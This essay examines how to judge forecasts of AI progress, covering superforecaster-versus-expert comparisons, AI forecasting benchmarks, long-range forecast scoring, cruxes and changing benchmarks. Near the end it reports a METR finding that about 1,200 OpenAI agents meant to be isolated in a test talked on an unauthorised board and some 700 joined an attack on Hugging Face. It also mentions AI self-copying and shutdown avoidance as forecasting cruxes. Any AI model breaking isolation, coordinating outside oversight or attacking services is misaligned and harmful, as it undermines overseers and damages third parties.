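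The two groups were about equally accurate overall, even though the experts were clearly more accurate on AI, because small differences on many questions can offset large ones on a few. If the four headline AI outcomes were yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier scores would total 3.28 and the experts' 2.33, which is about 0.94 lower, and so better. To make up the difference, the superforecasters would need to do better by only 0.028 per question on the other 34 questions. They would gain that much by forecasting 1% when the experts forecast 17% and the event didn't happen. The experts' greater optimism about climate technology also helped the superforecasters narrow the gap. The tournament's actual scoring was more complicated than this calculation.

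### Why four AI questions settle little

The experts gave the four AI outcomes between about 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave them. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The outcomes would then be 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the other group's. Someone who had started with equal confidence in the two sets of forecasts would now be over 98% confident in the experts'.

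But better language models contributed to all four results. If they explain the results completely, the four together provide about as much evidence as a single question, with a ratio between 2 and 4. At 3 to 1, the same person would be only 75% confident. The results are probably partly independent, since winning a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad required more than answering multiple-choice exams well. If they amount to two independent surprises of average size, the ratio would be about 8 to 1.

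Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting experts suggest treating the repeated underestimates of AI progress from 2022 to 2026 as one big correlated failure, and expect forecasters to do better later. That is a reasonable way to count the evidence, but it doesn't show that the failure is over. If people misjudge the pace of AI for some lasting reason, they will keep making the same mistake on each new set of questions.

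### How many questions would separate the groups

In the earlier example, one forecaster gives every event in a set 10% and another gives 25%. If 10% is right, the first forecaster's expected advantage is 0.15² = 0.0225 per question. On any one question, though, she gains 0.0525 or loses 0.2475, with a standard deviation of 0.09, four times her expected advantage.

A common standard is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. This requires roughly

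7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ expected advantage)²

independent questions. Here that is 7.85 × 16, or about 126. If the second forecaster said 15% instead of 25%, the number would rise to about 1,130, because cutting the gap to a third multiplies the requirement by nine.

Related questions add less information than unrelated ones. If questions come in clusters of four and the score differences within each cluster have a correlation of 0.5, organisers need 2.5 times as many questions, or about 315 instead of 126. A hundred AI benchmarks could therefore be a weaker test than 50 questions about unrelated subjects.

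Organisers also can't learn which group is more accurate from questions on which the groups agree. Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters' and experts' answers were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of LEAP forecasts with a clear connection to AI progress. Two of the exceptions would make good test questions. The median expert expects self-driving vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expects 8%. For 2040, the superforecasters expect AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales of newly approved US drugs, while the experts expect 25%. The superforecasters are more optimistic on the drug question, so using both kinds of question would stop a group from winning merely because it always expects more from AI.

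A convincing comparison on AI would probably need at least 125 questions on which the groups differ by about 15 percentage points. The questions should cover benchmarks, robotics, business use, investment and regulation, and resolve over several years. To show which group forecasts better in general, the organisers would also need a similar number of questions on subjects other than AI. LEAP asks about 60 to 70 questions a year, but many overlap, many won't resolve until 2030 or later, and the groups agree on most of them. LEAP may therefore not have enough suitable questions until well into the 2030s.

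### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

Superforecasters owe some of their reputation to a claim that they were 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts with access to secret information. In November 2013 David Ignatius, a *Washington Post* columnist, cited a participant in the project as saying that the top forecasters in the government's contest had done about 30% better than the average analyst.

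As evidence, people usually cite a later study by Seth Goldstein, the contest's programme manager, and colleagues. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for Good Judgment, report in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' prediction market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when the column appeared, so Ignatius probably had some other source.

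In this study, the winning method combined forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary participants, weighting and extremizing them as described above. The analysts traded in a market that had no such corrections, so the study did not compare superforecasters with analysts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022) originally described the study as a victory for superforecasters, but the wording was changed after a commenter objected. Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters.

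IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), which Yagudin co-wrote, puts the amateurs' advantage at 10% in a fair comparison, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the earlier review, he and his co-author found that a plain average of the amateurs' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Most of the famous 30% advantage therefore seems to have come from the statistical method for combining the forecasts.

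According to Good Judgment, superforecasters had their own market the following year, and it was about as accurate as the method that had beaten the analysts. This suggests that a superforecaster market would have beaten the analysts too. But the two comparisons come from different years and different questions, and nobody tested a superforecaster market directly against the analysts.

The analysts in the market may not have been typical either. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) notes that they chose to take part, which may have favoured people who like forecasting and are good at it. That would make analysts in general look better than they are. A commenter on the review by technicalities and Yagudin also pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble,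 which would make subject knowledge look less useful than it is.

A study of 217 forecasting problems about infectious disease offers a closer comparison. According to IFP, experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts who were also experienced forecasters did best. The experts in the study had volunteered to make forecasts, so experienced forecasters' advantage over ordinary experts could be larger. Still, the result fits well with the near-tie in the XPT. Superforecasters probably have a small advantage over experts on many subjects, but AI may be an exception because following it takes specialist knowledge. Technicalities and Yagudin gave only a 40% chance to the related idea that organisers should look beyond generalists to machine-learning researchers who are keen on forecasting.

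### AI systems join the comparison

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they can answer thousands of questions at little cost. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them on ForecastBench, which has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from data such as economic statistics and share prices. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

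In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model tested, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. Models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

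In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions, which no named system had done before. Its overall p-value was 0.41, while those for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it. The institute says they fit parity better than a lead for AI.

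The human forecasts in the comparison are also out of date, since the superforecasters last answered in 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare their scores with those of systems that faced different questions. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls the announcement clickbait. It objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their usual method. It also argues that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, resemble dataset questions and don't test the kind of judgment Good Judgment's clients pay for. These are good reasons not to generalise from ForecastBench to superforecasters at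 their best. But as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October post noted, the benchmark favours the humans in one respect, because their score comes from the median of a crowd, while a model's may come from a single forecaster. Cassi's system avoids this disadvantage by combining several models.

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that the systems may copy the market prices they can see. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's forecasters with the prices they were given. None of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had demonstrably beaten the price after he allowed for the number of tests. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecaster median. So the suspicion about copying is justified, but the superforecasters haven't clearly improved on the market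 on these questions either.

Metaculus runs a fresher comparison. It puts a team of its best human forecasters, the Pros, against a team of the top bots on identical questions, and hides the Pros' answers from the bots. A score of zero means that the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means that the Pros were ahead. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives these scores:

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
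|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The Pros won every time, but the latest gap, measured on 99 questions, could be due to chance (p = 0.247). The width of the confidence interval suggests that the difference on a single question had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so organisers would need nearly 1,700 questions to reliably detect a true gap of 1.25 points. About 35 questions would have been enough to detect the previous gap of 20.

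The individual results look better for the humans. When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots together on the 99 questions, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. Combining forecasts helped the bots. The best bot scored −4.51 on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams, which included weaker bots, did worse. This matches the earlier finding about small elite crowds of humans.

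Bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about 50 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in the latest cup completed as of July 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. It describes humans and AI as statistically tied. Metaculus' own bots, which use simpler methods, have done less well. *AI Forecasting in 2026* says that one ranked 33rd of 1,130 participants in the spring 2026 cup, but also 33rd of the 54 who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the median for that group.

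In LEAP's fifth wave, the median forecast for when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The July result doesn't resolve the question, because AI reached parity with the superforecasters but did not beat them. It does suggest that all three dates may be too late.

According to Good Judgment, many respondents who gave early dates for the milestone also thought it would mean little. One noted that the institute tests several systems every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the mark by chance. If 20 slightly weaker systems each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real chance would be lower because the systems answer many of the same questions, so their results are not independent. A system that kept its lead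 on new questions, against superforecasters answering at the same time, would be much harder to dismiss.

Even then, skill on general questions might not carry over to forecasts about AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. The instructions given to AI forecasters may be part of the reason. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, which would have led to poor forecasts on most AI benchmarks since 2022. Instructing a system to assume rapid AI progress doesn't seem to solve the problem. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the system then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what rapid progress would imply for each one.

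## Judging forecasts that resolve decades from now

A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety can't wait until 2100 to learn whose forecast for 2100 was right, so researchers have looked for evidence that arrives sooner. They have checked whether accurate short-run forecasters hold particular views about the distant future, and they have examined long-range forecasts whose dates have passed. They have also asked forecasters about nearer events and about what a future panel will think.

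### Short-run accuracy as a guide to 2100

The simplest approach is to trust the forecasters who have been right so far. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament (XPT) with the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

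A correlation near zero could mean that forecasting skill has nothing to do with beliefs about risk. It could also mean that 38 questions measured skill too poorly to reveal a link. With 169 people, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.15 in either direction, and luck in the accuracy scores shrinks any real relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here means how strongly the same people's scores on two similar sets of questions would correlate. If reliability is 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which researchers could easily miss, while a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.35, which they would almost certainly notice.

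The reliability may well be that low. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulated contests between forecasters whose probabilities differed in how close they were, on average, to the true ones. Even 100 questions were too few to clearly separate the better forecasters from the worse, because luck in which events happened affected the scores much more than these differences did. The XPT had fewer than 50 resolved questions, and several of them depended on the same advances in language models.

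The null result therefore doesn't show that good forecasters lack insight into 2100. But it does count against the idea that either side is simply bad at forecasting. If worried and unworried people differed greatly in forecasting skill, some sign of it should have appeared. For now, a reader can't use the participants' records to choose between their forecasts for 2100.

Accuracy at predicting other people's answers hasn't proved a better guide. In the XPT, people who did this well gave lower risk estimates, but *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey about computer systems that might have experiences of their own, found that the skill was mostly unrelated to respondents' beliefs. Only four of about 50 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The clearest pattern was that better predictors expected very large populations of digital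 minds to arrive faster. Each person's score came from only two questions, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that people who understand their peers are generally more cautious forecasters.

Another set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should put 90% of her trust in the experts' forecast. If he doesn't, her trust in the superforecasters' forecast should rise only from 50% to 52%, because both groups expected that outcome. Other 2030 questions cover the labor force participation rate in rich countries, spending on computer research, global temperature and the use of nuclear weapons.

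The 2030 results will also let researchers check whether the people who were most accurate over three years are still the most accurate over eight. If they are, the case for using track records to judge forecasts for 2100 will be stronger, though accuracy over longer periods will still be untested. Otherwise, there will be little reason to expect three-year accuracy to help with a forecast 78 years ahead.

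### A 25-year test from world politics

When Philip Tetlock collected predictions for his 2005 study of political experts, he also asked some participants about events up to 25 years away. The last of these forecasts resolved in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts on a topic if it was central to their professional work. The Brier scores in the table are averages over all three periods, and lower scores are better.

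| | Nuclear proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

The proliferation experts were clearly more accurate than the other participants, who were well educated and followed world affairs. They also did better than a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. They did not succeed by predicting danger everywhere. When experts put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Expertise made no detectable difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders.

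This is the best evidence that some people can forecast 25 years ahead, but it rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, survey and period as separate observations, although a forecast about Pakistan over 10 years overlaps heavily with one over 25. Participants also spent only about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. On that scale, forecasts of a 3% and a 0.001% chance of extinction from AI would both have to be entered as zero.

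Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that, unlike AI, change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against drawing broad conclusions from easy questions in a quiet period of history. The contrast between the two topics, nuclear weapons and secession, may be more useful than the forecasters' success. The researchers suggest that nuclear expertise helped because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while there is no comparable science of secession. AI forecasts depend partly on engineering trends, such as the growth of computing power, and partly on how companies and governments react. By analogy, expertise might help more in forecasting the engineering than the reactions, but the study can't show this.

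The researchers also extrapolated the decline in accuracy beyond 25 years, using data from only three time horizons. Their curves suggest that border forecasts become as inaccurate as always answering 50% after a little more than 50 years, and that proliferation experts' forecasts would still be more accurate than that after 100 years. But always answering 50% is a very weak baseline for rare events. At a base rate of 12%, it scores 0.25, while always answering 12% scores about 0.105.

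### The nuclear war forecasts

In 1997, the same participants estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. These forecasts are more like those about AI catastrophe, because they concern a disaster with no useful record of how often it happens, and some won't resolve until 2097.

| Average forecast, from 1997 | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
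|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Other participants | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

No such attack happened by 2022, so the experts, who had thought one less likely, have the better scores. Those scores don't help in choosing between the groups' forecasts for 2097, which are nearly identical. They even slightly support more worry about the years still to come. Someone who held the experts' average views in 1997 and then saw 25 years without an attack should put the probability of one by 2047 at (29 − 11)/(100 − 11), or about 20%. The same calculation for the other participants gives about 15%.

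The experts' better scores may also be due to luck. If the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of 25 years without an attack (0.95²⁵). If a nuclear attack had happened in the first decade, the experts would have scored worse than the others (0.85 against 0.73). The same problem affects every forecast of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, because each year without one improves the scores of the people who gave it the lowest probability, whether or not they judged the risk correctly.

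Researchers can check one thing about a long-range forecast without waiting, which is whether its parts fit together. If an event has a constant probability f in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance within five years, a constant risk would give 41% within 25. An answer of 15% instead implies that most of the 25-year risk falls in the first five years. The forecaster may have a reason for thinking so, or may just have stayed too close to the first estimate. In Tetlock and colleagues' data, most people whose five-year estimate was above zero raised it too little for the longer periods to match a constant risk. The proliferation experts came closest to matching it, and they were also the more accurate group. Organisers could apply the same test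 to any panel's answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100. A forecast that fails the test without a good explanation deserves less trust, but many wrong forecasts will pass it.

### Old predictions about AI

Old predictions about AI itself would be more relevant, but the best-known review of them contains a serious mistake. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They reported that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

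The comparison between experts and non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 review was wrong. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the error to a mistake in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The main clue was that their public dataset didn't record who was an expert. People still cite the review to argue that AI researchers know no more about the future of AI than anyone else, but it provides no evidence for that.

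The finding about 15 to 25 years does not depend on that comparison. If people always thought AI was about 20 years away, their forecasts would depend on when they were asked and not on anything they had learned. But in the AI Impacts surveys, the 50% date for machines that can do every task was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in December 2024. The wait shrank by 27 years while about eight years passed, so the researchers must have been responding to something besides the passage of time. The latest figure falls within Armstrong and Sotala's range, but a forecast that AI is close isn't wrong just because earlier ones were premature.

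AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* concludes that such predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative. It finds two plausible biases towards early dates, one because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and the other because optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. Surveying everyone on a conference's author list avoids the second bias but not the first.

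### Finding nearer questions that matter

Instead of asking who has been accurate in general, organisers can look for a nearer event that should change a person's mind about the distant one. Such an event is called a crux. Suppose Lena gives AI catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance. She thinks there is a 20% chance that some alarming event will happen by 2030. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 30%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 5%. Her numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The expected size of her change of mind is

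0.2 × 20 points + 0.8 × 5 points = 8 points

This is a simple measure of a question's value of information. Lena's expected rise of four points must balance her expected fall of four, because if she expected her forecast to go up on average, she should raise it now.

By this measure, a good crux needs a reasonable chance of resolving either way, so the most frightening scenarios are often too unlikely to make good cruxes. If an event would raise Lena's forecast from 10% to 90% but has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening by 2030, its value is about 0.16 points.

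In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a procedure for finding good cruxes. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three skilled generalist forecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that probability and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Interviewees could also assume that one of these events had happened and say what they would want to know next. Repeating this produces a branching diagram, or conditional tree, with a new extinction forecast at the end of each branch.

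The team turned the answers into 75 resolvable questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecasts of extinction. The team compared 13 of the questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 ranked above all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025).

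One of the best 2030 questions asks whether AI systems will take important rights or resources away from people on a large scale. It counts events such as freezing assets that affect at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year, or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. This scored 3.55% of the maximum, which is what a forecaster would gain from learning for certain whether AI causes extinction. The best platform question scored 0.28%. (These percentages come from a more complicated formula than the one used for Lena, so they aren't comparable with her 8 points.)

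The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, since their users choose questions out of interest rather than for their relevance to extinction. Eight people is also a small sample, and they had to answer difficult questions very quickly. The greatest uncertainty is whether people will change their minds as they predict, and the two surveys on AI and virology gave some reason to doubt that they will. McCaslin and colleagues suggest going back to their own forecasters in 2030 to check.

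### Eight weeks of argument over AI risk

In a related project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes that would bring opposing groups closer together. In April and May 2023, it recruited 11 domain experts who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and proposed questions that would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

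The concerned and sceptical groups estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The medians moved closer together, but many participants said the arguments weren't the reason. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after GPT-4.

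One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of one concerned and one sceptical participant had forecasts 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer was expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points.

That seems a small reduction for the best question 22 people could find in eight weeks, but large reductions are mathematically difficult. If two people give a crux the same probability, neither can expect it to narrow the gap on average, because each person's possible rises and falls cancel out. The gap can shrink on average only if they disagree about how likely the crux is. Suppose Maya gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks the crux is 60% likely and would move to 24% if it happened and 14% if it didn't. Tom gives catastrophe a 0.12% chance,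 thinks the crux is 20% likely, and would move to 0.5% if it happened and 0.025% if it didn't. If the true chance of the crux is 40%, the gap between them will shrink on average from about 19.9 percentage points to 17.8. Almost all of that change comes from Maya, because even quadrupling Tom's forecast would move it by less than half a point.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue intended goals. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power, since they tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. Neither group expected to learn much about catastrophe from AI's near-term economic effects or from progress in many of its capabilities. If they were right, even a perfect record of forecasting benchmarks would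 be weak evidence that someone is right about extinction.

It isn't clear that anyone has ruled on the METR question. The closest recent event is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a test, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. This is the kind of real demonstration of dangerous behaviour that the sceptics said would influence them. But breaking out of a test isn't the same as copying oneself or resisting shutdown, so it doesn't by itself show that the crux has been met. It would still be useful to ask the 22 participants whether the attack changed their forecasts.

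The groups agreed more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar chances that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed. Events by 2030 can be good evidence about the concerned group's fast scenario, but most of what might happen by then need not change the mind of a sceptic who expects four more centuries of human control.

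### Letting a future panel decide

When no measurement captures what organisers want to know, they can let a future panel decide the answer, as LEAP does with its scenario question. The experts' average answer of 23% for "rapid" progress was a forecast of the share of the panel's votes in 2030, not a probability.

Very different beliefs can produce the same answer to this question. Suppose Rosa is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", because she expects moderate progress and knows that some panelists are easily impressed. Omar thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. The blogger titotal reports that LEAP scores these answers by squared error. Under that rule, Omar's best answer is the average of his two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, which is also 23%. If LEAP used the plain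 distance between forecast and result, his best answer would be 0%.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025) first raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard compared it to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't reveal how likely she is to win. In another example, organisers ask what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano has erupted. The result will be close to 0% or 100%, so Bouchard thought that someone who saw a 51% chance of an eruption should answer 100%.

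That would be right if the organisers scored plain distance, but under squared error the best answer is 51%, the forecaster's real probability. LEAP's method therefore works well for the volcano, provided forecasters understand the scoring, because everyone will be able to see whether it has erupted. But organisers only need a vote when future panelists might disagree, and the less certain their agreement is, the less readers can learn from a predicted vote share about what the forecaster expects to happen.

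The institute's researchers defended the method on two main grounds. First, people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, so nobody could score a direct forecast of "rapid progress" or pay forecasters for its accuracy. Second, the researchers trust the panel more than any individual. Ezra Karger gave the example of Bob, who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Bob's own opinion is useless, but he may still accurately predict what his colleagues will say.

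Both points are good reasons to ask for the vote share, but not to ask for it alone. As titotal replied, a single number can't separate what Bob thinks of AI from what he thinks of the panel. At least one respondent has also said that he misread the question. titotal would first ask for the probability of each scenario, then for the chance that it will be the panel's most common choice, or for the share of votes it would get if it came true. The first answer would earn nothing, but the others could be scored. This is close to the "shadowing" that Karger and his colleagues themselves recommended in 2022. Asking for percentiles of the vote share would be a smaller change that would also help. Rosa would have put 23% for all of them, while Omar would have put 0% for the 75th and 100% for the 90th.

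The institute corrected its wording, but Karger disputed that the mistake had a large effect on the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report was still valid, but noted that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that readers were likely to quote this one.

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even in the "slow" one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less progress had no lower option, and the list may have led them to treat that much progress as the minimum. One of the paper's authors replied that "slow" was meant to include anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The objection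 now looks stronger for robots than for software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimates that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview can complete software tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time, although freelance jobs are probably messier than METR's tasks.

Relying on a future panel becomes riskier as the resolution date moves further away. LEAP's organisers have planned at least three years of surveys from 2025, so even the 2030 vote may require them to extend the project or bring people back. LEAP's question about whether most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists could depend on people who haven't been born yet, and whoever chooses those later members will influence the answer. The meaning of "AGI" may also change, and a panel in 2060 might decide that a system isn't AGI when today's members would have immediately agreed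 that it was.

### When the yardstick changes before the date

Measurements can change too, and the AI tests that panels use most often are changing within a year or two. Epoch AI published a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026, after finding errors that affected 42% of the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. If the seven missing problems all had wrong official answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored 86% on the old version and 100% on the new one. A forecast of "90% by 2030" could then have come true only on the new version.

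SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, had already been used to score forecasts for the end of 2025 when OpenAI published its audit of the faulty tests two months later. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as "flawed". The old forecasts don't need rescoring, because the question was about the published score. But the result is a weaker measure of AI's ability to fix software than the forecasters and organisers probably believed when they chose the question.

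METR says its time estimates are unreliable above 16 hours because its current tasks include too few long ones. This could affect LEAP's forecasts of when AI will complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability, because the Mythos preview's estimate at 50% reliability had already reached the 16-hour limit when its estimate at 80% was only about three hours. METR also revises its methods. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a correction that lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, enough to change how a question resolves when the estimate is near its threshold.

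Even on an unchanged test, the same model can get different scores. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out how to play unfamiliar games. A model takes the test through a harness, the software that presents the games and manages what the model remembers. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. If a forecasting question had asked whether AI would reach 80% in 2026 without naming a harness, judges could have defended either a yes or a no.

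Good resolution criteria can prevent most of these disputes. Here is a version of that question for the following year:

> Will an AI system score at least 80% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games by 31 December 2027? A score will count only if the ARC Prize Foundation has verified it on the standard harness in use on the day this question opened. If the foundation changes the games or the harness, the organisers will use a score on the old version that is available by 30 June 2028. Otherwise, three judges named in advance will estimate what the score on the old version would have been.

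The last sentence brings back some subjective judgement, but only if the measurement fails, and everyone knows beforehand who will decide. If the old and new versions overlap for a while, the judges can run the same systems on both and work out how the scores correspond, much as statisticians link an old price index to a new one.

Voiding the question would be simpler, but it can bias a panel's record. Suppose a question about METR's measure has a threshold of 20 hours, and the organisers void it if METR can't give a reliable figure. If progress is slow, METR will report a low number, and the forecasters who expected slow progress will get the credit. If progress is fast, the measure will hit its limit and nobody will be scored, so the forecasters who expected fast progress can lose points on that question but can't win any. Over many such questions, the cautious forecasters would look better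 than they are. A threshold below the measure's limit avoids this, since "at least 16 hours" is enough to settle a question about 10 hours.

Careful wording can't keep a test useful for decades, however. In a review drafted mostly by language models and then checked by people, Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. They also describe contamination, where test questions end up in models' training data. They recommend tests with new questions every month and tests that evaluators keep secret. These would help track progress from month to month, but it is difficult to forecast a 2050 score on questions that keep changing.

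For distant dates, organisers are better off asking about quantities that people will probably still want to measure, such as employment, electricity use and deaths from particular diseases. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 prediction that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so it is easy to see that the forecast was fairly close. A 1975 prediction that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000 is harder to score, because a judge would first have to decide what speed that meant and how often the system had to reach it.

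Official statistics can also disappear or change definition over several decades, as Open Philanthropy warns, so questions that rely on them need a backup source too. These questions measure AI progress less directly. If employment falls sharply by 2050, a panel that predicted it will deserve some credit, but someone will still have to work out how much of the fall AI caused.
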